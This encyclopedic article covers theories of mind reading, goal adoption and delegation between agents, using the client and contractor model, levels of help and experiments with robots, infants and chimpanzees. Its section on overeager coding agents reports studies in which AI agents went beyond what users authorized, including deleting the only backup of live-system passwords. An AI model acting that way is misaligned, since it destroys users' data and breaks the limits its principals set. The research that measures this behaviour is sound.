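# Mind Reading, Goal Adoption and Influence Among Agents

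## Beliefs, goals and dependence between agents

Mind reading, often called theory of mind in the literature, is the attribution of beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent. An agent is any person or artificial system that acts on its beliefs to reach its goals. People routinely read minds without noticing. For example, a driver guesses that the woman at the kerb wants to cross, and a waiter sees that a guest wants the bill. Someone who knows what another person wants can help by adopting that person's goal, and can also influence the person by changing what they believe or want. Both uses of mind reading are studied by philosophers, developmental psychologists, and computer scientists who build programs that have to work with people and with one another.

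Much of the vocabulary comes from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues at Italy's National Research Council in Rome. Since about 1990, they have asked what must happen in individual minds for agents to interact at all. They start from a standard model of a single agent.

### One agent

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model explains an agent's actions by what it believes, what it wants, and what it has decided to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out the role of intentions and plans in a 1987 book, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea into an architecture for software agents in 1991.

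Suppose Ana wants to be at her sister's for dinner at seven. She also wants to finish a report tonight, but she cannot do both. She believes the 6:10 train will get her there in time, so she decides to go and to take that train. She now has an intention, which affects her later decisions. When a colleague proposes a call at six, she declines without weighing the dinner against the report again. Then she reads that the railway has cancelled the 6:10. She still wants to be at the dinner, but she no longer believes that train will get her there, so she drops the plan and looks for a bus.

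In the conference lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) prefers the word "goal" to "desire" because people pursue many things they do not long for, such as duties and other people's requests. In his account, a goal is a state of the world that an agent wants to be true, whether or not the agent is acting on it yet. An intention is the last stage of a goal, after the agent has chosen it and settled on an action, rather than a separate part of the mind. It has two layers, the intended outcome and the intended action. For example, Ana intends *that* she be at the dinner and intends *to* take the train, and she can switch to a bus without changing the intended outcome.

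Some philosophers doubt that beliefs and desires exist. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* recounts, they argue that everyday psychology is a badly defective theory whose beliefs and desires will be abandoned, like witches and phlogiston (the fire-substance of early chemistry). *Healing Social Sciences' Psycho-phobia* (Castelfranchi, 2015) defines a goal more modestly than everyday psychology does, as a representation that can guide action because the agent keeps testing results against it. A programmer can build such a representation, which weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, since the account still needs beliefs that an agent can reason with.

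### Another mind

Researchers disagree about how people read minds. One view is that people apply implicit knowledge of how minds work, and the other is that they use their own minds as a model. Gordon (2025) defends the second view in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* and describes it as inverse planning, in which an observer reuses the system that plans her own actions to work out which goal would have produced the movements she sees. The definitions below hold on either view.

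Attributions can nest, and the depth of nesting is the order of mind reading. Ana's thought "my sister wants help in the kitchen" is first order. Her thought "my sister thinks I want to sit down" is second order, because the belief she attributes is itself about somebody's mind. Second-order attributions matter when people bargain. For example, a buyer who needs the car today cares a good deal about whether the seller knows it.

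Paglieri and Castelfranchi argue that people read minds mainly because they need to change them, and that researchers have underrated this reason. Calling it the main reason is a strong claim that would be hard to test, and people also read minds to avoid interfering with each other or to help. But the claim does draw attention to the fact that mind readers usually want something, which the common picture of them as spectators leaves out.

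### Power and dependence

An agent that reads other agents' minds often wants help. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, base their theory on the fact that no agent can do everything its goals require. They define a task as an action paired with the state of the world it should bring about. An agent has *power* over a task if it has the skill and resources to bring about that state by that action, in a given context and at a given time. Each agent also has a degree of ability between 0 and 1, which is its probability of success. If an agent has power over a task, its degree of ability is above a high threshold, and if it lacks power, its degree is below a lower threshold. A degree between the two thresholds leaves it undetermined whether the agent has power.

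Dependence joins one agent's lack of power to another agent's power. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, wrote the relation out in logic. Agent x depends on agent y for an action a, with regard to a state p, when all of these hold:

- x has the goal p;
- x cannot do a;
- y can do a;
- if y does a, then p will eventually be true.

Suppose the e-mail server at a research centre has gone down. John wants to send a message but cannot reset the server, while Carol can. John therefore depends on Carol even if neither has thought about it, which is why Falcone and Castelfranchi call this *objective* dependence. They also count an agent as dependent if it could manage alone but would find that less convenient. This is realistic, but it means that almost any task someone would rather delegate counts as dependence.

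The more the message matters to John, the more he depends on Carol, but he depends on her less if three other colleagues could also reset the server. He may need any one of several people, or all of them together. Castelfranchi points out in the 2011 lecture that dependence does not always pass down a chain. If Carol needs the porter's key to get at the server, John needs the porter too, but if she needs a dentist, John does not thereby need the dentist.

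Agents act on the dependence they believe in, and they can be wrong about it. John may not realize that he depends on Carol, because he overrates his own skill with servers or does not know that she can help. He may also believe that he depends on her when he does not, because he does not know that he could reset the server himself or that she is no better at it than he is. Judging what other agents depend on is harder still, since their goals are less visible than one's own. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore distinguish who actually needs whom, whom each agent believes he or she needs, and what everyone else believes about that.

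Objective dependence should hold whatever the agents believe, yet Falcone and Castelfranchi also argue that an agent does not really have a power it is unaware of, because it will never decide to use it. Taken strictly, this would make John's imaginary need for Carol real. They avoid this by speaking of a power that the agent has "objectively and potentially", and the rest of their analysis works only if power is understood this way.

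### Exchange and cooperation

Two agents may depend on each other for different goals or for the same goal. In *reciprocal dependence*, each needs the other for a different goal of its own. This leads to exchange, in which each helps the other to get something in return, and neither cares about the other's goal for its own sake. In *mutual dependence*, they need each other for one goal that both have. For example, John and Carol are mutually dependent if both want to submit a grant application by midnight, John has written it, and only Carol can bring the server back. Once both know that they depend on each other in this way, they have the basis for cooperation in the strict sense.

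*Through the Minds of the Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1998) argues that a rational agent in an exchange should try to take the other's help and give nothing back. Under mutual dependence, an agent that lets its partner down also defeats its own goal. A cooperating partner also often has good reason to report that something has gone wrong, while a trading partner may prefer to keep quiet.

The advice to cheat suits only a single deal between strangers. When people meet again, a good reputation is worth money, and Castelfranchi himself treats building one as an investment. The argument against cheating a cooperative partner assumes that both contributions are necessary. In a team of forty, where the work would get done without any one member, someone who shares the goal can still leave the effort to the rest.

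### How a belief opens a bargain

In Miceli and Cesta's server example, Carol also needs something. She wants a translation between English and ancient Greek, which John knows very well. The two in fact depend on each other reciprocally, and a trade would suit both. But Carol does not know that John knows any Greek, so she will not seek his help, and as things stand he has nothing to offer her.

Once John tells her, the two can bargain, even though neither has gained a new skill and the server is still down. Carol also has to believe that resetting the server will get her the translation. The two tasks are otherwise unrelated, so John has to link them by promising to translate if she does the reset or threatening not to if she refuses. The favours must also be of comparable size, since few people would translate a book in return for a five-minute server reset.

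Miceli and Cesta leave the story there. A few changes to it show how far bargaining can come apart from the facts.

| What is true | What John and Carol believe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | Carol does not know that John reads Greek | No exchange; John can wait or ask a favour |
| Each needs the other | Both know it | They can trade a reset for a translation |
| John needs Carol, but he reads no Greek | Carol believes that he does | They can strike a bargain that John cannot keep |
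| Carol needs John, but he could reset the server himself | Both believe that he could not | Carol can charge for a reset that John does not need |

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, John can really negotiate only with agents who believe that they can do what he needs and that they need him for something, provided that he knows about them. Such beliefs are enough to start the bargaining, but whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the beliefs are true. Falcone and Castelfranchi also propose a measure of John's bargaining position. Each possible partner adds to it according to the abilities on both sides, but adds less when others compete for that partner. If two other colleagues also want Carol's time and have something to offer her, her contribution falls to a third. This equal split is crude, because Carol may well take the best offer and turn the others away.

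If beliefs about dependence determine who can bargain, an agent can gain by changing those beliefs. It can deprive another agent of a resource, or merely convince the other that the resource is gone. It can awaken a want that the other cannot satisfy alone. It can also talk down its competitors or advertise its own skill, perhaps with a certificate whose cost makes it credible. Falcone and Castelfranchi list all of these tactics and note that the belief in dependence resulting from the first two need not be true. They offer definitions but no data, so how easily real people fall for such tactics is a separate empirical question. They also left a computer simulation of the theory to later work.

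### Weak and strong social action

John's dealings with Carol are social, but not everything an agent does around others is. Castelfranchi made this distinction in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), and his 2015 chapter illustrates it with a person running down a corridor who swerves to avoid a moving obstacle. The obstacle might be a door blown open by the wind or another person. If the runner treats the other person as just another moving object, the swerve is not a social action.

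An action becomes *weak social action* when it rests on beliefs about another agent's mind. For example, a runner sees that the man ahead means to turn left for the stairs, so she passes him on the right. In *strong social action*, the runner also has a goal about the other's mind or actions, as when she calls out because she wants him to notice her and stop. Closing a door to keep people from looking in is also strong social action, because its purpose is to affect what other people do, while closing it against a draught is not social.

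For Castelfranchi, whether an action is social depends on what the agent has in mind, not on its behaviour. He accepts the odd results of this view, such as that someone who prays to the spirit of a river is, from his own point of view, acting socially. The distinction can also be hard to apply in practice. One of two identical movements can be social and the other not, so an observer needs evidence about what the agent had in mind to classify them. Such evidence is hard to get for infants and computer programs.

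Castelfranchi also thinks that weak social action is not enough for collaboration. Two people may each intend to do their own part and correctly expect the other to do the same. On his view, collaboration also requires them to have goals about each other. Each must want the other to do their part, and may act to make sure it happens.

### Delegation, adoption and influence

In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi reduces the ways agents use and serve each other's goals to three basic ones. *Delegation* is including another agent's action in one's own plan, with or without that agent's agreement. *Goal adoption* is coming to have a goal because one believes another agent has it. *Influence* is acting so that another agent, choosing for itself, does or wants something.

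John could get his server back through any of them, and Miceli and Cesta describe the corresponding strategies. If he knows that Carol needs e-mail herself this afternoon, he can wait for her to reset the server, delegating the job to her without saying anything. If resetting it is part of her role, or if she owes him a favour, he can count on her to adopt his goal once she knows of it. Otherwise, he has to influence her, which he can do with his Greek. His choice depends partly on the office, since colleagues in a very competitive one are unlikely to help without getting something in return. It also depends on his other goals. If he is trying to show everyone how capable he is, he may not want to ask for help at all.

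## A client and a contractor: delegating a task and adopting a goal

In a fictional example, Nadia is making a trifle for six guests and asks her flatmate Tom to fetch half a litre of whipping cream from the corner shop by five o'clock. When he agrees, she delegates a task and he adopts a goal. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) call someone in Nadia's position the client and someone in Tom's the contractor, even if no money changes hands. Their theory describes what each must believe and want for the arrangement to work.

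### Taking on someone else's goal

In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi defines goal adoption with a formula:

(Goal-adopt x y p) = (R-Goal x p (Bel x (Goal y p)))

R-Goal stands for a relativized goal, which an agent keeps only as long as it holds a particular belief. So x adopts p from y if x has the goal p relative to x's belief that y has the goal p. Tom wants there to be cream in the kitchen because he believes that Nadia wants it. If she texts him that she no longer needs any, he loses both the belief and the goal and can turn round, whereas someone who wanted cream for his own coffee would still go and get it.

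The formula concerns only what x believes. If Nadia changes her mind and Tom misses the message, he still has the adopted goal and comes home with cream that nobody wants. The belief is also not enough on its own, since Tom knows of many people who want things and does nothing for them. He needs a motive, which the formula leaves out. Castelfranchi puts it at the top of a chain:

1. *Motive:* Tom wants Nadia to help him move a wardrobe on Sunday.
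2. *Adoptive goal:* he wants Nadia to get her cream.
3. *Adopted goal:* he wants there to be cream in the kitchen.
4. *Intention:* he intends to buy it at the corner shop.

In Castelfranchi's account, means take their value from the ends they serve, so Tom can lose the adopted goal in two ways. He may stop believing that Nadia wants cream. Or he may learn that she will be away on Sunday and lose his reason for doing what she wants, even though he knows she still wants cream as much as ever.

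Castelfranchi distinguishes three kinds of motive. With a terminal or altruistic motive, which he thinks is rare, the helper wants the other person to get what she wants and expects nothing more. With an instrumental motive, the helper wants something in return, like the butcher, the brewer and the baker in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. A cooperative motive arises from mutual dependence, so Tom would have one if he and Nadia were giving the dinner together. Castelfranchi admits that this could count as a special case of the instrumental motive, because the helper gains too, but he keeps it separate because the gain is shared.

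An agent can therefore adopt another's goal without being benevolent. A baker may work out which loaf a customer wants, and want her to have it, only because she will pay for it. A helper's motive probably does affect how much thought he gives to the task. If Tom is helping Nadia only to get his wardrobe moved, he has done enough once she is content, but if the dinner is his as well, he has a reason to notice that the trifle also needs raspberries.

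*Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives a rival account that requires much less. On this account, even a cup adopts a goal when someone pours coffee into it, because it then serves that person's purpose, though Luck and d'Inverno do not think the cup really has a goal. Agents with motivations of their own adopt a goal only if nothing else they could pursue would serve those motivations better. This leaves room for altruism, because Luck and d'Inverno count any desire or preference as a motivation, and concern for someone else could be one. The accounts differ mainly over the role of belief. A cup has no beliefs about what the coffee drinker wants, so it cannot stop holding coffee when she changes her mind.

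### Relying on someone who has not agreed

Rosa needs the path outside her building clear of snow by eight. She knows that her neighbour Karim usually shovels it at seven, so she stays indoors and lets him. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this *weak delegation*, and it requires all of the following:

- Rosa has the goal that the path be clear.
- She believes that Karim has the power to clear it.
- She believes that he will clear it in time and, since he has a mind, that he intends to.
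- She prefers to have it cleared by him.
- She has the goal that the path become clear through his work.
- As long as she has that goal, she also has the goal of not shovelling the path herself.

The conditions up to and including her preference make up her trust in Karim, and the two goals after it make up her decision to rely on him. The final condition explains what happens when she sees that his car has gone. She no longer expects him to clear the path, so she gives up the goal of having him do it and loses her reason for staying indoors.

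Karim does not need to know any of this. Falcone and Castelfranchi even allow weak delegation to things without minds, so Rosa could rely on the sun to melt the snow. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, notes that this notion of delegation is broader than the usual one in organisations, where a manager who delegates also hands over powers, resources and duties.

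Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, express the difference between waiting and asking in a logic of belief and choice. In this logic, an agent intends a result if she wants it, does not believe she already has it, and believes that others will not bring it about unless she intervenes. Someone who delegates *passively* wants another agent to produce the result and thinks this may happen whatever she does. Someone who delegates *actively* believes that the other agent will not act unless she intervenes. They prove that someone who delegates actively intends the other agent to produce the result, while someone who delegates passively does not. So Nadia intends Tom to get the cream, but Rosa wants Karim to clear the path without intending it.

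Their version of passive delegation is looser than weak delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi require Rosa to believe that Karim will clear the path, but in the logic she only has to consider it possible. A person who stays in bed hoping somebody will shovel, but thinking it unlikely, would then count as delegating, so the definition doesn't clearly separate relying on people from wishing.

### Making an agreement

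Tom would not have bought cream unprompted, so Nadia has to ask. *Strict delegation* rests on an explicit agreement and always comes with *strict adoption* by the contractor. Before they talk, Nadia wants the cream, believes that Tom can get it and prefers to get it through him, and Tom believes that he can get it. Once he agrees, all of this becomes mutual belief, which means that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. They also come to believe mutually that:

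- Nadia expects Tom to get the cream in time;
- she has the goal of getting it through him and of not fetching it herself;
- Tom believes that she wants it;
- he intends to get it for her;
- he has a social commitment to her to do so.

Tom makes this commitment to Nadia, so it differs from the joint commitment of partners in a shared plan.

Suppose instead that Nadia leaves a note asking for cream, and Tom reads it and sets off without replying. He has adopted her goal, but she does not know it, so she may buy cream too. A one-word text from him would prevent this. Taken literally, mutual belief is an endless series of nested attributions that nobody could work through. But people may not need to if they treat a request and a clear reply as settling the matter.

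### How much the client leaves open

In *closed delegation*, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only carries it out. Nadia's request comes close to this because she named the product, the amount, the shop and the time. In *open delegation*, the client specifies the task incompletely, perhaps by naming only the result. "Get us a dessert for six" would leave the planning to Tom. A client can also let the contractor decide whether to act. Nadia could tell Tom to buy wine if they look likely to run out, and he would have to judge what counts as running out.

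Clients leave tasks open partly for convenience and partly because the contractor may know more than they do. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that the client also cannot know what the contractor will find. Nadia does not know whether the shop has cream today, and Tom will find out when she is not there. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree. Open delegation also lets people carry out a plan that none of them knows as a whole. Tom can get the cream without knowing that it is for a trifle or telling Nadia how he got it.

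The client also decides who checks the result. She can check it herself, leave that to the contractor or a third person, or skip the check. The contractor has more autonomy when she specifies less, leaves him more decisions and checks less. Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that her trust in his particular abilities determines how much autonomy she gives him on each point. If Nadia trusts Tom to pick a shop but not to read a label, she lets him choose the shop but asks for a photo of the carton.

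### Five ways to run the errand

The contractor can also decide for himself how closely to follow the request. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, and the errand could go in any of these ways:

| Level of help | What Tom brings home | Requested action | Requested result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Whipping cream from the corner shop | Done | Achieved |
| Overhelp | The same cream, and raspberries because the trifle needs them | Done | Achieved, with an addition |
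| Critical help | Whipping cream from the supermarket, because the corner shop has a long queue | Changed | Achieved |
| Critical overhelp | Whipping cream and raspberries from the supermarket | Changed | Achieved, with an addition |
| Hypercritical help | Lemon sorbet, because he remembers that one guest is allergic to milk | Not done | Not achieved, but he protects an interest that Nadia had overlooked |

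Literal help requires little mind reading, because Tom only has to understand the request. To buy raspberries, he must also know what the cream is for. To bring home sorbet, he must be confident that Nadia would put her guest's health before the trifle if she thought of it.

To give critical help, Tom must know which parts of the request matter to Nadia. If she chose the corner shop because its owner is struggling, then buying there was part of the result she wanted, so Tom failed to achieve that result when he went to the supermarket. The same purchase can therefore be critical help or a failure, depending on the client's goals, which the contractor may be unable to infer from the request.

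### How helping leads to conflict

A *collaborative conflict* arises because the contractor tries to help the client more, or better, than she asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi divide such conflicts into those in which the help endangers the client's goals and those in which the contractor exceeds his role.

Help can endanger the client's goals because the contractor does not know the rest of her plan. Nadia wanted literal help and has asked another friend to bring raspberries, so when Tom overhelps by bringing some too, she has twice as many as she needs. If he gives critical help instead, he has to go to the supermarket, which is farther away, and may get back after the guests have arrived. Client and contractor can also disagree about what an action will achieve. For example, the supermarket may have only low-fat cream, which Tom thinks will whip but Nadia knows will not.

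Conflicts over roles can arise even when the help works. Suppose Tom is right about the allergy and everyone likes the sorbet. Nadia may still object that she decides what her guests eat, and that he could have phoned. A kitchen assistant who changed a restaurant's dessert without asking the chef would be in more trouble than Tom.

A client may also get less help than she wanted. Nadia might have left the recipe open on the counter, expecting Tom to buy whatever was missing. If he brings only cream, he has done what she literally asked but not everything she meant. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) add such *sub help* to the mismatches they examine in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*.

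They think that most of these conflicts end quickly, because the contractor means well and usually has the client's permission to take some initiative. They call him *entitled* to do something if both know that she is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. They set aside conflicts caused by misunderstanding or the contractor's own interests. This keeps the theory simple, but in practice misunderstanding is hard to distinguish from excessive help. When Tom comes home with sorbet, Nadia may not be able to tell whether he overruled her or misheard her.

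### Testing the theory

The levels of help are definitions, so experiments can test whether they are useful but not whether they are true. The theory also makes some claims about people that could be false, such as that departing from a request can cause friction even if the result is good, and that clients specify less of a task when they trust the contractor's abilities.

*Redefining User Expectations* (2023) reports a direct test of the theory with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition hall in Rome. Visitors told a small humanoid robot which artistic periods they liked and how much crowding they would tolerate. The robot then offered each visitor two virtual tours in random order. One tour provided literal help by showing the most important works from the visitor's preferred period. The other provided critical help, for which the robot also considered important works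 from other periods and avoided crowded virtual rooms, where simulated noise spoiled the pictures and commentary.

In the study's statistical models, critical help raised satisfaction with the tour by about 12% and lowered satisfaction with the robot's behaviour by about 9%. This looks like a collaborative conflict, in which people like the result but not the liberty the robot took to get it. However, the researchers had predicted that critical help would improve both ratings, and they used conflict to explain the drop only after seeing it. The theory fits either outcome, so the experiment supports it only weakly.

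The measurements also have problems. Visitors rated the robot's behaviour by saying how its choice compared with the artistic habits they had described, so a tour made up entirely of their favourite period was bound to score well. The gain in satisfaction with the tour was statistically significant only among visitors who received critical help first, although the discussion of the results describes it as independent of order. Visitors may also have liked the tours chosen through critical help because those tours steered them away from the noise.

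In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) tested overhelp with 373 people in Italy. Each participant chose a tower of four coloured pieces and told a robot, shown in video clips, which piece to move. In the literal condition the robot moved only that piece, and in the overhelp condition it moved the next one as well. The robot built the tower correctly for some participants and failed for others.

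Overhelp made no difference on average to participants' trust in the robot's abilities. They trusted a competent robot somewhat more if it overhelped, with a mean of 4.77 against 4.45 on a six-point scale, but overhelp made no significant difference when the robot was incompetent. Competence had a much larger effect, raising mean trust from 2.96 to 4.61. Participants were also willing to leave more of a new tower to a competent robot, as expected from the theory.

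The robot was unlikely to misjudge what participants wanted, because they had already chosen the finished tower. Tom does not have that advantage when he guesses about raspberries. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to initiative when the goal is clear, but not how a contractor should act when it is unclear.

### Assistants that do too much

Developers of AI assistants now face this problem. A coding agent is a program in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text) can read, change and delete files on a user's computer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether they did anything the user had not authorized. One request was to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, and another was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three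 of the four agents deleted the backup.

Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials across 500 scenarios and found that the product often affected the rate of overstepping more than the language model inside it did. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of trials and OpenHands in 1.1%. OpenHands stops to ask before it continues, while Claude Code ran with its permission checks switched off. Stopping to ask did not noticeably reduce the work done. OpenHands completed 75% of its tasks and Claude Code 70%, though the OpenHands figure leaves out trials that timed out.

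The same researchers tested what happens when the user states the limits of the task. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the user stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the user didn't. The scenarios were hand-picked, and the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied the wording and the files.

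*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Neither figure measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because both sets of researchers designed their scenarios to elicit overstepping. Qu and colleagues also had to decide in advance what each request implicitly allowed. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, they had to settle what the contractor was entitled to do, which client and contractor may disagree about.

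Stating limits had a larger effect in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Without stated limits, Claude Code made changes beyond the request in 13 of 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. With them, none did so in any task. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code, it reached only 49%. That agent kept trying to write to memory files, was refused and left work unfinished.

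A client can therefore prevent a good deal of unwanted help by closing the delegation, but only if she thinks of the limits first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably understand the request in several ways. Most people who ask an assistant to tidy up, for example, would not think to tell it to keep the only copy of their passwords.

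### Asking or acting

If the client has not made herself clear, the contractor can ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides when to ask the user a question. It keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants. Before asking a question, it simulates the user's possible answers and estimates how well it could act after each one. It then subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the value of acting now includes the chance to try again, minus a penalty for the effort of the correction.

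The shop has no whipping cream. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 70% chance that double cream will do. The right cream is worth 10 to Nadia, the wrong cream is worth nothing, and calling her reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If Tom buys double cream without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If he calls first and can get whatever she asks for, it is 10 − 1 = 9, so he should call. Now suppose the shop is downstairs and he could exchange the wrong carton for the right one, which would reduce the value by 2. Buying without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so he should just buy it. The coding agent that deleted the passwords could not undo its mistake, so by the same reasoning it should have asked first.

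Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated household, where it prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

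The researchers also gave ambiguous factual questions to ordinary language models that reason at length before answering. These models asked for clarification less often when set to reason harder, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to work on the answer rather than to check whether they had understood the question. More reasoning may therefore make an assistant more likely to act on a guess. However, the models tested were small, and language models also played the users. Real users may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

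Developers can also train an assistant to recognize when to ask a question. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one that did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

An assistant can also state its assumption and carry on, so that the user can correct it. Under OpenAI's published rules, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, its models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. An assistant that answers a vague request without comment may have decided that a question was not worth asking, or may not have noticed that anything was missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore sorts research assistants' answers by whether they asked a question, stated an assumption or showed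 no sign of noticing the gap.

### When people resent the help

Even a correct guess can annoy the person it is meant to help. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a trial of PEARL, an AI assistant that offered advice while people played a game. Four of the ten players disliked its interruptions. One complained that it gave the answer before anyone had asked, and another that it commented on changes the player was still making. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several welcomed PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. Ten players are too few to show how common this reaction is.

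*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests one reason for such reactions. Unrequested help can threaten a person's view of herself, and she may then avoid the assistant. Falcone and Castelfranchi's conflicts over role are similar, but they concern what the client has allowed the contractor to do. Nadia could allow Tom to improve on her shopping list and still feel, when he brings home the raspberries, that he does not think she can plan a dessert.

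## Help that nobody asked for: infants, attempts and other people's interests

Tom bought cream because Nadia asked him to. People also help strangers who haven't asked, and they start before they can say much. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested this with 24 infants aged 18 months and a man the infants had just met.

### Infants and a clumsy stranger

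The man had trouble with ten different tasks. Each task also had a control version, with the same objects and similar movements but nothing for anyone to put right. Four of the tasks show how the versions differed:

| Task | The man has a problem | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker by accident and cannot reach it | He throws it on the floor on purpose |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top |
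| Books | A book slips off a stack as he tries to add it | He puts the book down next to the stack |
| Flap | A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he reaches in vain through the hole because he does not know about a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

An infant who just likes picking things up or opening doors should do so equally often in the problem and control versions of a task. Each infant saw five tasks as problems and the other five as controls, so for each task 12 infants saw the problem and 12 saw the control. After something went wrong, the man looked only at the object for ten seconds. For the next ten he also glanced at the infant, and in the last ten he named the problem, for example "My marker!" He never asked for help or gave any reward or praise.

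In six of the ten tasks, including the four above, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, though each had five chances. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them. In the other four tasks, the problem made no significant difference. The infants may not have understood what was wrong, or may not have cared. With only 12 infants per condition in each task, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

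### Chimpanzees

Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that had grown up with people. A caretaker they knew well played the clumsy adult. The chimpanzees fetched objects she was reaching for 5, 10 and 9 times out of 13, compared with 0, 3 and 0 times in the controls. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that reaching is the easiest case because an outstretched arm shows both what the person wants and what would help.

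People had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over objects they were holding. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) therefore tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a person they hardly knew, alongside 36 infants. They varied whether the person reached for an object and whether the person offered a reward for it. Both species helped more when the person reached, and the reward made no difference.

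The animals and infants who had helped then took part in a harder version, in which they had to climb or get past obstacles to fetch the object. They still helped, but as often when the person was not reaching for the object as when they were. Warneken and colleagues think the helpers had learned earlier that the person wanted the object. The helpers may also have formed a habit of handing it over, so this version is weak evidence that they were reading the person's goal.

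In a third experiment, a chimpanzee tried to get into a room with food in it, and another could release the chain that held the door shut. The nine potential helpers released it more often when their partner needed that door to reach the food than when the food was behind a different one. By the last two trials, the rates were 89% and 39%. The helpers did not beg for a share afterwards.

Chimpanzees seem to need more prompting than infants. In the first of these experiments, infants gave 77% of their help before the person called them by name or looked at them, compared with 47% for chimpanzees. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists another experiment in which chimpanzees helped one another more when the partner begged. Some of their help may therefore be a response to a request, which takes less mind reading than noticing an unmet goal.

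### Replications and rival causes

The result with infants has held up. According to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, researchers have found such helping in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, at rates that vary from place to place. But many infants don't help, even at the original age of 18 months. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, about 53% of infants that age brought back a pen that the experimenter had dropped.

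It is harder to say how much of this helping is natural. Warneken and Tomasello argue that 18-month-old infants are too young to have had much encouragement to help. In *Goal Slippage*, Michael and Székely (2017) cite later observations that parents commonly encourage children of 11 to 25 months to help at home and praise them for it. They also describe an experiment where children were more likely to help an adult who had rolled a ball back and forth with them than one who had played alongside them. Many helping studies begin with a friendly game like this, which may raise their helping rates. In *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) add that comparisons between children and apes rely too heavily on children from Western countries.

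### Whose goal is it?

The control versions show that infants respond to the man's goal, since they do not help when he has thrown the marker away. They do not show how the infants interpret that goal. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and three of them differ on how much an infant has to understand about another person's mind.

Warneken and Tomasello think that the infant understands what the man wants and wants him to have it, for his sake. In Castelfranchi's terms, she adopts his goal from a terminal motive. Several findings that Michael and Székely review fit this. Rewarding 20-month-olds for helping made them less likely to help later. Toddlers helped when the adult was out of the room and when he had not yet noticed his accident, so they were probably not trying to please him. Two-year-olds' pupils widened when an adult dropped a crayon and could not reach it, and the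 children calmed down just as much when somebody else handed it back as when they did so themselves. But when helping meant giving up a treasured object from home, 30-month-olds still helped, though less often, and 18-month-olds rarely did.

Michael and Székely offer an explanation that needs no concern for the man at all. They call it *goal slippage*, and it works like this:

1. The infant sees the man reaching for the marker.
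2. She represents the outcome that his movement is heading for, which is the marker in his hand. She does not represent it as something that *he* wants.
3. In her mind, seeing an outcome and producing one use the same kind of representation, so this one prompts her to act just as a goal of her own would.
4. She puts the marker in his hand.

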